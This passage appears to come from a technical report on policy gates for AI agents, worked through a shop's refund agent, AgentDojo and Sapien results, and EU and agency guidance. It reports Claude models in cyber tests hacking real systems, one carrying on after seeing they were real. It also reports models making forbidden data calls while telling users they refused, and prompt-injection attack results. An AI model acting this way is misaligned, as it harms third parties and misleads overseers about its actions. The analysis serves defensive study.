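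### Isolation that was assumed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had run without the isolation it had assumed was in place. The case did not involve a compiled policy. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models on fictional targets, some of them in environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

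Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

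Internet access was outside the declared behaviour (D) but inside the enforced behaviour (E), and for about three months nobody compared either with the observed behaviour (O). Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs in real time, could have revealed the problem sooner. A successful connection from a test machine to any outside address would have shown that the isolation wasn't working.

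The prompt's false statement that the models had no internet access may have made things worse. Anthropic reports that it led the models at first to take the real systems for part of the exercise. When signs emerged that the targets were real, one model carried on, another convinced itself that they were not, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. It considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it has an interest in that judgement. At the time of the disclosure, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

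Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first saw signs of the problem. It plans more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its partners, and wants test environments to meet the same security standard as its other systems.

The shop makes a similar assumption when it relies on a network rule that lets the agent's machine reach only the gateway and the model provider. It can test the rule by trying to contact the payment company from that machine, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the network.

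### Drift

The three sets may agree at launch, but later changes can make them differ. Suppose the shop's old model usually offered a replacement for a broken lamp, and its successor usually offers a refund. The rules and the record stay the same, and every refund is within the limit, but O has changed. The reviewers may have accepted the 100-dollar limit because they expected refunds to be rare.

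A tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. If an update makes look_up_order return the customer's card details along with the order, the R1 rule still permits the call, even though nobody asked the reviewers about card details when they approved reading orders.

An exception can also outlast its purpose. Suppose the reviewers let the agent refund up to 200 dollars during one week in December, while the supervisors are away. If nobody withdraws the exception afterwards, the gate keeps allowing refunds that the reviewers approved only for that week.

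Upgrading an agent can disable enforcement. Rampart can add its checks to OpenClaw, the personal assistant mentioned earlier, by editing OpenClaw's source files. An OpenClaw upgrade removes those edits, and file operations then bypass the policy until someone runs the set-up command again. If the new version has changed the code that Rampart edits, the checks can fail without warning.

#### Checking the reviewed definition

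Kaptein and colleagues propose a way to detect changes to an agent's definition. When an organisation registers an agent, it records the agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools, along with a hash of its definition. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. At the start of each task, the policy engine recalculates the hash and rejects the agent before its first action if the hash differs from the registered one. Any change to the prompt or tools therefore requires a new registration, which retires the old hash.

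The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. How much the check would detect depends on what goes into the hash. If the definition contains only a model's name, the hash stays the same when the provider changes the model behind that name. The same applies to look_up_order if another company runs the tool and changes its code without changing its description. The shop would need to specify an exact model version and keep repeating the tool tests described earlier. Because the check runs at the start of a task, it also misses changes made during the task.

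Any edit changes the hash, whether it is important or only corrects a spelling mistake, so someone has to decide how much review each change needs. OpenAI's list of changes that trigger a new review, described earlier, could serve as a starting point. Registering a new hash without looking at the change would only clear the warning.

The policy needs a version number too. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging the active version with each decision, so that people can later check the decision against the rules in force at the time. The shop could store the hashes of the review record, the policy and the agent's definition together. An engineer who edited any of the three would then have to get the combination approved again.

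Gradual changes in behaviour are harder to detect. Kaptein and colleagues cite evidence that the behaviour of multi-agent systems can shift over long interactions even when each step looks acceptable. They suggest tracking behaviour over many tasks, but say that deciding when a shift is large enough to matter is an open problem.

#### Expiry dates

The drafter can handle the December exception by writing it as a separate permit and scheduling its removal for the end of the week, which leaves the 100-dollar rule in place. Removing the permit too early only causes a false denial, which is easier to notice than an excess permission.

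RunAgents applies the same idea to individual approvals, which expire after a set time (four hours in its example). Silverlock goes further and gives each task its own credential, which expires no later than the task does. An expiry date on the shop's whole policy would force a regular review, but a missed renewal would stop the agent completely.

### Evidence for changing a policy

Logs can provide evidence that a policy is too broad or too narrow, but in Silverlock's design nothing can expand a task's permissions while it runs. Each kind of task has a template that lists the permitted actions, and the system denies all others. When a task starts, the system grants only the actions that the template permits and that both the person or service behind the task and the agent's own service have authority to take. Resource owners' rules can restrict these further.

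A separate process reviews the templates against the logs. It may propose withdrawing a permission that many successful tasks have left unused. It may also propose a new one if the same refusal keeps occurring in failed tasks and both the task's purpose and the resource owner support the change. A policy owner decides on each proposal. An approved change applies only to future tasks and, according to Silverlock, "never widens the active task."

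This rule matters because an attacker can create evidence by repeating a request. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the shop's agent request a 900-dollar refund fifty times. A system that learned from refusals during the task might treat the request as normal and allow the fifty-first. Under Silverlock's process, the gate would refuse all fifty, and at most a proposal would then go to a person. Removing unused permissions requires the same care, since some exist for rare emergencies.

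Permissions can shrink during a task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Before the model receives the confidential report, the system withdraws access to the processor and the support desk, and it holds the report back until every part of the gate has confirmed the change. A hidden instruction in a ledger then tells the agent to send the account history to the support desk. The system refuses, even though the agent was originally allowed to contact that desk. Nobody can restore the permission during the task, so any work that needs it requires a new task.

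Silverlock presents this as a reference architecture and reports no measurements. Cloudflare also sells the kind of network services the design needs. The rule about future tasks doesn't depend on those services, and the shop could adopt it by never loading a broader policy while a task is running.

Silverlock also advises organisations to start with one agent and use its logs to decide which permissions it needs. This advice would turn O into D if followed carelessly. If the shop's agent had been issuing second refunds on the same orders, a policy built from its logs would permit them. The policy owner has to compare each proposed permission with the review record as well as the logs.

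## Harm within permitted actions and the cost of refusals

The shop's gate can work exactly as the reviewers intended and still let the agent do harm. In such cases the judgement condition fails, because an approved action turns out not to be acceptable.

A rule can permit actions that the task doesn't call for. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent mistakes the question for a complaint and refunds 80 dollars. The R2 rule permits a refund of that size on the customer's own order, whatever the customer asked for.

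Permitted steps can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a customer sends a lamp to a former partner, who redirects the parcel to a new home. The agent looks up the order, which R1 permits, and emails the delivery details to the customer, which R3 permits. The customer now has an address that the former partner wanted to keep private.

Sometimes the agent's text causes the harm. A customer asks whether a lamp with a cracked cable is safe to use, and the agent answers that it is. The answer isn't a tool call, so the gate never receives it.

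### Payments to permitted payees

Yu and colleagues tested their compiler, NOMOS, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, in which an agent pays bills and manages standing orders. The benchmark has no written policy, so they wrote a one-page policy themselves. NOMOS turned it into three rules:

- The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
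- It may change something only if the user asked for a change.

The test paired 16 ordinary tasks with nine attacker goals and ran each pair twice, for 288 attacked runs. The attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none with it, and with the gate no payment reached the attacker's account. The agent still tried to obey the attacker in 122 of the gated runs, and the gate refused the attacker's call in all of them.

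In 8 of the 288 pairs, however, an injected instruction led the agent to pay someone the policy allowed. The instruction asked for a transfer that included the account number of the user's recent dinner companion, and the agent usually paid the companion. The companion was in the transaction history, so the payment passed the rule on payees. It also passed the rule on unrequested changes, because the gate treats any payment to a known payee as requested. The written policy was stricter about this, so the failure is partly due to how the policy was translated into the gate's rules.

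The eight payments came to 710 dollars. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 pairs and the total was 41,250 dollars. Most of that came from four payments of 10,000 dollars in a task where the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal is met, so these losses don't appear in the attack success rate, which was zero for both models.

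A rule that trusts the transaction history also depends on who can add to that history. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could become a known payee by first sending the user a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks can't do this, so the results don't show how well the gate would handle such an attack.

### Permission from a document or from a request

Progent derives its policy from the user's request instead of a standing document. In its automatic variant, a language model writes the rules when a task starts and updates them as results arrive. Yu and colleagues ran this variant on the same banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as both the agent and the policy writer. They also ran some simpler defences that come with AgentDojo.

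| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Choosing a set of tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic variant | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the payee's account. In one, the user gave only the name of the file containing the bill. A policy based on that request can't restrict the payment to the right account, so it can allow a payment to an account number that an attacker planted.

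The NOMOS rule blocks payment to the attacker's account because the user hasn't named that account and it isn't in the history. But the genuine account number also appears only in the bill, so the rule blocks the legitimate payment too.

A standing document can set limits that hold however a user words a request, but the people who write it don't know what the user will want on a given day. The request shows what the user wants but often omits details needed to write a precise rule.

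The tests without an attack used only 16 tasks, each run three times in each setting. The agent completed 38 of 48 runs with no defence, 34 with NOMOS and 30 with Progent. The drop from no defence to NOMOS and the gap between NOMOS and Progent could both be due to chance. The NOMOS gate refused only three calls in its 48 runs, and some runs failed without any refusal.

Yu and colleagues also tested a rival system with a fairly small model. They report that Progent's developers, using automatically written policies, measured a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo and a drop of about three percentage points in task completion.

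### Measuring what remains permitted

An attack tests a gate only on the calls that the agent proposes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests defences on calls that no agent has made. For each AgentDojo task, it builds a set of possible tool calls, labels each one as needed or not, and records whether the defence would allow it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust the rent after a notice from the landlord. The agent needs to change scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. The unneeded calls include setting that payment to a wrong amount, reading a different file, and redirecting another payment to an attacker.

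Sharma and colleagues call their main measure over-privilege leakage. If U is the set of unneeded calls and w(c) is a weight for the harm that call c could do, then:

leakage = (sum of w(c) over the calls in U that the defence allows) ÷ (sum of w(c) over all calls in U)

Reversible actions have a weight of 1 if they affect only the user, such as reading the user's own data, and 3 if they affect someone else. Irreversible actions have a weight of 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they affect other people or money. A gate that refuses everything has no leakage, so the researchers also measure sufficiency, the share of needed calls that the defence allows.

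The shop could apply the same method to its own policy. Suppose a customer complains about a broken 80-dollar lamp in order A-77. The agent needs to look up that order and refund 80 dollars. The shop then tests four unneeded calls:

| Unneeded call | Weight | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another of the customer's orders | 1 | Allow |
| Refund 100 dollars on order A-77 | 27 | Allow |
| Refund 150 dollars on order A-77 | 27 | Refuse |
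| Refund an order under another customer's number | 27 | Refuse |

The leakage is 28 ÷ 82, or about 34%. A perfect translation of the review record would give the same figure, because the reviewers approved refunds of up to 100 dollars in general and this conversation needs only 80.

Sharma and colleagues measured five defences and four artificial baselines. One baseline allows every call, another refuses every call, and the table shows the other two. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls.

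| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the request | 8.1% | 96% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | A program tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules and updates them | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes access rules once per task | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
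| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| Baseline: correct tool names | Any arguments pass | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
| Baseline: correct tools and arguments | Only the listed arguments pass | 0.2% | 91% | Not measured |

The two baselines in the table show that allowing exactly the right tools, without restricting their arguments, still leaves more than a third of the weighted excess open.

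Leakage doesn't predict how much work a defence prevents. Progent and AC4A have nearly the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Progent didn't reduce task completion in this test, whereas Yu and colleagues measured a 16.7-point drop. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Progent's policies, completion fell by 5.2 points. The earlier result may therefore be due more to the model that wrote the policies than to basing them on requests.

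Permission Assistant, CaMeL, Progent and AC4A differ too little in leakage to be ranked reliably. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest rely on the researchers' rules for what a task needs. When the researchers repeated the test with identical input, 2% to 9% of a defence's decisions changed. They scored Auto mode on a smaller set of calls than the other four defences. All five defences adapt to the task, so the results don't show how a fixed policy from a design review would score.

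### Policies written for each task

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write a separate policy for every request to a general-purpose assistant. They argue that a fixed policy can't suit such an agent. For example, sending money is appropriate when the user asks the agent to refund someone, but it would be theft if the user had asked for a summary of an inbox.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and writes a policy. An attacker's text in an email or on a web page can't influence it at this stage. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls. For the request "Refund the broken lamp in order A-77", a policy in Sapien's language might be:

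```
look_up_order(order_id="A-77")@order .
issue_refund(order_id="A-77",
             amount_cents=PREDICATE(is_lamp_price))

def is_lamp_price(amount):
    return amount == order.result["lamp_price_cents"]
```

The dot means "followed by", and "@order" stores the result of the lookup. The agent must look up the order before it refunds anything, and the refund must equal the price in the result. The sequence ends after one refund, so Sapien would refuse another. During the task, Sapien tracks every point in the sequence that the agent could have reached. It refuses a call that fits none of these points and reports the failed condition to the agent.

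Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", leave the details to another source. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has read the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy. A policy can also use a language model for a narrow check, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document, but the check can only further restrict what the policy's exact rules permit.

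Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against an agent completely under an attacker's control. They counted an attack as blocked only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that would achieve the attack's goal. They also compared Sapien with a simpler policy that only lists the tools each task may use.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked with a list of tools | Blocked with Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
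| AgentDojo, range over four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, with longer tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon attacks are harder to block because they use the same tools as the task. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the attackers' goals for that benchmark themselves. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of some text, such as the contents of a report the agent was supposed to write.

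With Sapien, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, their success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. The main drawback was that tasks took longer, an average of 679 seconds instead of 548 on Toolathlon, mostly because of the time the model spent writing the policy.

### What a design review can still settle

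Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed policies suit single-purpose agents like the shop's. If the shop also used task policies, its reviewed policy could set their outer limit, as the fixed policy does in Zhu and Wang's gateway.

The outer limit matters because Sapien treats the user's request as a source of authority. That is reasonable for a personal assistant that manages the user's own account, but the shop's customers can't authorize their own refunds. If a customer asked for 900 dollars, a policy that followed the request would permit the refund, but the R2 rule would still refuse it. The Sapien policy above also leaves the customer number unrestricted, while the Cedar rules would check it.

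Reviewers can also decide which actions need a person's approval. That decision depends on how easily an action can be reversed and how much risk the organisation accepts, and Tiffany and colleagues point out that neither can be inferred from a request. They suggest applying a separate confirmation policy after Sapien. Reviewers also need to consider the choice of tools, because Sapien can't effectively restrict a tool that runs any code the model writes.

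If a model writes a new task policy for every conversation, nobody can approve each one in advance. Reviewers could instead examine a sample, including policies for vague requests such as "Sort out my order". These are likely to be the broadest, because Sapien doesn't make vague requests more precise. Reviewers could also specify which sources may fill gaps in a policy, and exclude customers' attachments.

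### Combinations of permitted steps

Yu and colleagues found a case in AgentDojo's travel tasks where permitted actions combined to cause harm. The user had asked the agent to email a particular address, and an injected instruction led it to send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there. The policy forbade sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named, but the user had named this one. No rule stopped the agent from reading the numbers or putting them in that email.

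*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

The shop could prevent the harm in the redirected parcel case by removing the new address from what look_up_order returns. A rule against emails after any lookup would also work, but it would stop the agent from answering most questions about orders. Reviewers can find such cases by listing the data each tool returns and checking where the other tools could send it.

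### Words and tool calls

A gate does not stop attacks that ask only for text. In Yu and colleagues' travel tests with Gemma, four of the five successful attacks only required the agent to recommend a particular place. In AgentDojo, 36% of the attacks that Sapien's policies left possible share a single goal, which is to make the agent output a sentence. The shop needs another control for its answers about damaged lamps, such as fixed wording or a rule in its procedures that staff handle safety questions.

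An agent's text can also give a false impression of what the agent did. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models tools for retrieving sensitive data, such as patients' records, and tried to persuade them to misuse those tools. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden call but refused the request in its final answer.

This happened 219 times, across all six models, even when the prompt told them to check that each action was authorized. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in its answer. Some models may have retrieved the data and then decided not to share it, but someone reading only the chat would still wrongly conclude that the agent had not accessed the records.

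Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the tests with a gate that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without it, although the test could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 percentage points. With a neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the answer fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

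A gate can limit damage without making the agent more cautious. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized an attempt to manipulate it but made the tool calls anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide what was allowed. The gate blocked those calls, but an agent that reasons this way may use any permission that a broad rule leaves open. The tests date from February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

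### The cost of false denials

How much useful work a strict rule prevents depends on the task. Yu and colleagues compiled similar policies for AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks and again used Gemma as the agent.

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed when nobody was attacking, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
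| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The gate made the Slack agent nearly useless because the rule permits only targets that the user named. The agent's legitimate tasks often involve posting to a channel or opening a link that it found in someone's message, and attackers try to make it take the same kind of action. The shop's agent would probably lose much less of its usefulness, because it mostly acts on the signed-in customer's own orders.

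Agents can sometimes recover from a refusal. In the Toolathlon tests of Sapien, they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. In AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. Tiffany and colleagues explain that those refusals usually affected the one action the task required, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it. The shop's agent would also have no alternative if a refund were wrongly refused.

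#### Approval fatigue

The shop could send refused calls to a supervisor, but earlier research cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) shows that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents, four of which asked for approval frequently in at least some situations. They didn't measure whether frequent prompts lead people to grant agents too many permissions.

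False denials make supervisors more likely to approve requests out of habit. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a gate for changes to airline baggage and found that 40 of the gate's 42 refusals were wrong. A supervisor who received those 42 requests would be right to approve 40 and could easily approve the other two as well.

#### Pressure to widen rules

A team can also stop the complaints by loosening the rule. In Yu and colleagues' Slack tests, one version of the compiled policy was looser because it contained faulty rules that never took effect. With that version, the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks, and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. Repairing the rules stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks to 14.3%. Teams have a clear incentive to choose the looser version, though the tests don't show how often they would.

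Suppose the shop's supervisors receive thirty requests a day for refunds between 100 and 120 dollars, nearly all for lamps that broke in transit. Raising the limit to 150 dollars for every order would end most of the requests, but each mistaken refund could cost up to 150 dollars. A narrower change would permit refunds of up to 120 dollars when the courier has recorded the damage. Either change goes beyond R2, so the reviewers would have to approve it.

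### When refusals help

Refusals can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. Reddy and colleagues added four hand-written gates to the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. In a repeat with 750 runs each, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The gates helped because the airline tools carry out any correctly written call, even one the policy forbids. Without the gates, 78% of failed runs left wrong data in the database and produced no error message. For example, an agent may cancel a non-refundable booking and report success, with no warning to the agent or the customer. If a gate blocks the forbidden change, the agent can still complete the task, as in Yu and colleagues' airline tests.

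Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the tasks where a gate refused something, while the small rise on the other tasks could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of gates raised success slightly.

Gates add little if the tools already make the same checks. In the retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes. The success rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, over 64 runs in each condition. That difference could be due to chance, but one gate had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

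A correct refusal doesn't help if the agent has no permitted way forward or can't find one. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The explanations given with refusals may account for some of the improvement, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test refusals without them.

GPT-4o mini is an old model. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test run only once. Every test of the gates used the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The gates only prohibit specific actions, and a call goes through if no gate blocks it or if a gate breaks. The results therefore support accurate refusals in general, not default-deny in particular.

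If the shop's refund tool pays whatever amount the agent enters, it resembles the airline tools, and the R2 rule prevents errors that nothing else would catch. The refusal should also include the next step, for example that refunds above 100 dollars need a supervisor, so that the agent can pass the case on instead of trying again.

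## What a compiled policy can show an auditor or regulator

If an auditor asks the shop to show that its agent issues only refunds the reviewers approved, the shop can provide five kinds of document. Each supports a narrower claim than a quick reading might suggest.

| Document | Claim it supports | Claim people may read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Review record | Reviewers considered these tools, data and threats, and made these decisions. | The running agent follows those decisions. |
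| Policy | A gate that applies these rules refuses a 120-dollar refund. | The gate enforces all six statements in the record. |
| Approval signature | A named person accepted this version on this date. | The rules match what the reviewers meant. |
| Decision log | The gate received these calls and made these decisions. | The log covers everything the agent did. |
| Test results | These test calls got these decisions on this version. | The gate will decide every other call correctly. |

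### Following one refund

Suppose the auditor picks the 80-dollar refund for the broken lamp and finds this entry in the gateway's log:

```
caller:     C-1041 (from the sign-in token)
action:     issue_refund
arguments:  customer C-1041, order A-77, 8000 cents
decision:   allow
rule:       R2, limit per call only
policy:     version 7
```

The auditor can follow the refund back in three steps:

1. *From the entry to the rule.* The auditor retrieves version 7 of the policy and runs the same request through Cedar, which should allow the refund again. A different answer would mean that the entry, the stored policy or the gateway is wrong.
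2. *From the rule to the statement.* The rule's source label leads to R2. The words "limit per call only" also warn the auditor that the rule covers just part of the statement.
3. *From the statement to the approval.* The signature shows who accepted version 7, and whether that person also accepted the list of requirements the policy doesn't enforce.

The first step works only if the log stores both the customer number from the token and the one the model supplied, because the rule compares them.

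The trail doesn't show whether the agent complied with all of R2. The limit applies to the total refunded on the order, so the auditor also has to add up every refund on order A-77.

The auditor also can't tell from the trail whether the lamp was really broken, whether the order belonged to customer C-1041, or whether the money arrived. To check those facts, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a photograph, the order system's records and the payment company's statement. If the review record doesn't include the reviewers' reasons for choosing 100 dollars, the auditor can confirm that the gate applied the limit but can't judge those reasons.

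### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires risk management (Article 9), record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry association. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

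According to Parliament and the Council, the delay happened mainly because neither national authorities nor the technical standards that would help companies meet the requirements were ready. Until those standards exist, an auditor has no agreed European test for whether a gate with a compiled policy is enough.

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, but the Omnibus excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or automation. If the refund agent were high-risk, each article would require different evidence. The review record would be relevant to risk management, the decision log to record-keeping, and the supervisor's role in R2 to human oversight. The Cedar rules alone couldn't cover all three because, for example, an automatic refusal involves no human oversight.

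The Omnibus describes the high-risk requirements by the risks they address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and lack of transparency. That description does not mention default-deny or a policy derived from a design review. A default-deny gate may limit the damage from an attack, but it does little about bias.

Companies that already have a high-risk system on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period for as long as the system's design stays the same. Lawyers would have to judge whether loosening a policy counts as a design change. Version numbers and hashes, which a company might keep anyway to detect drift, would at least show what changed and when.

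The Omnibus also sets out powers for the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. The Office may order a company to explain its system and keep relevant documents, and it may appoint outside auditors. During an inspection, its officials may ask staff to explain records. A shop that builds its agent on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

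The AI Office can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A company it supervises would therefore risk a fine if it replied with a policy as proof that its gate enforces every statement in a review, and left out the list of gaps.

### The guidance from six cyber agencies

In May 2026, six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The advice isn't binding, but several of its recommendations cover the same things as the shop's gate.

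| Recommendation | Evidence the shop could offer | What that evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit agents to an approved list of tools and versions | The three permits | Tool versions, which the rules don't mention |
| Check authorization centrally for each request | The gateway's log | Requests that bypass the gateway |
| Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | A test in which the gate refuses a call | Proof that the case reaches a supervisor |
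| Keep agents from writing to logs | The list of accounts that can change the log | Changes by staff who have access |
| Check that tool use follows documented security policies | The links from the rules to R1, R2 and R3 | R4, R5, R6 and the rest of R2 |

The agencies come close to asking for default-deny but don't name it. They want organisations to restrict agents to authorized actions and to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. But they also recommend deny lists and explicit "do-not-do" rules, which would fit a default-allow system just as well. They recommend threat modelling before deployment, but not a policy derived from a design review.

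Some of the guidance's invented scenarios show how logs can mislead. In one, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then exploits the agent's broad privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the actions carry the agent's identity. Similarly, the entry for C-1041 in the shop's log shows whose token the gateway received, but someone else may have been using that customer's account.

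In another scenario, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

In a third scenario, several agents approve a payment together and each keeps part of the log, so nobody can easily tell which one caused an error. The shop's single agent avoids this problem, but its gateway still records only decisions. In further advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends logging outcomes as well as actions. For refunds, that means keeping the payment company's response with the decision.

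The joint guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A well-documented policy doesn't show whether paying refunds is such a task.

### A proposed format for checkable claims

*From Intent to Execution Grant*, a September 2026 preprint from the security company Chengdu Havenlon, proposes a format for recording and checking what a gate authorized. Each decision covers one action with every detail fixed, such as refunding 60 dollars on order A-77. The gate allows the action only if it fits a trusted statement of what someone requested, the policy permits it, and all the required evidence is valid. The gate refuses if evidence is missing, expired or conflicting, so the format has default-deny built in.

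The policy has two parts. The root policy sets limits that nothing else can override, and the operational policy can only add restrictions. The shop could use its compiled rules as the root policy and let managers tighten them day to day.

When the gate reaches a decision, the system creates a "release contract". This records the decision, the policy versions and the period of validity, along with hashes of the action, the evidence and other relevant facts. Unlike a log entry, the contract is used before the action happens. If the gate allows the action, the system can issue a single-use permission. Before the refund goes out, the system checks that the action, the policy, the evidence and the other facts have not changed.

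This check could stop two copies of the agent from each refunding 60 dollars on the same order at once. If the order's refund total is among the recorded facts, the first refund changes that total and invalidates the second copy's permission. The second copy then has to ask again, and a rule limiting total refunds would block the request.

The preprint defines four levels of conformance:

| Level | What the system must provide |
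|---|---|
| 0 | A decision with a consistent reason, and refusal of malformed requests |
| 1 | Also a fixed identity for the action, recorded policy versions and a derivation that others can check |
| 2 | Also a release contract and a single-use permission for that exact action |
| 3 | Also an independent verifier, published tests and comparisons between implementations |

A company must reach Level 2 before it can claim full conformance. The shop's gateway does roughly what Level 0 describes.

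Even Level 3 doesn't show that every refund passes through the gate. The preprint therefore lists six things that any claim about a real deployment must state. For the shop, adapted to its simpler gateway, they might be:

| Item | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Protected effects | Refunds that the agent initiates |
| Components that can cause them | The refund tool, and any program with a payment key |
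| Place of the check | The gateway |
| Trusted components and keys | The gateway, the refund tool, the sign-in system and the payment key |
| Other routes ruled out | A direct connection from the agent's machine to the payment company |
| Failures outside the claim | Excessive totals, unjustified complaints and a stolen payment key |

An auditor could test most of these answers, including the blocked connection.

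The evidence for the format is preliminary. The researchers built a small version for financial transfers, which gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 further trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. But the test system kept its records in memory and made no real payments. The program that made the decisions and the program that verified them also shared some code, so the same mistake could affect both.

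The format starts from a trusted statement of what someone requested, not from a design review. If the shop's drafter had mistakenly typed 100,000 cents in the R2 rule, the release contract for a 1,000-dollar refund would correctly record that the policy permitted it. Adding a hash of the review record to each contract would identify the record but wouldn't show that the rules match it.

### Two views of responsibility

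One view is that a compiled policy makes governance testable, because an auditor can run its rules instead of only reading a description of them. If the shop claims that its agent can't refund more than 100 dollars at a time, the auditor can send a refund call for 120 dollars and see whether the gate blocks it.

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, makes a related argument, though not specifically about compiled policies. Its author criticizes a UC Berkeley risk-management profile that would bring in a person after an agent had worked unsupervised for a set time or number of calls. An agent preparing a report may search, fetch data and delegate work without pausing, so the important decisions may come before the checkpoint. The author prefers controls that check each action against approved limits before it happens. These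 controls come from the author's own catalogue of 48, and the commentary reports no tests of them.

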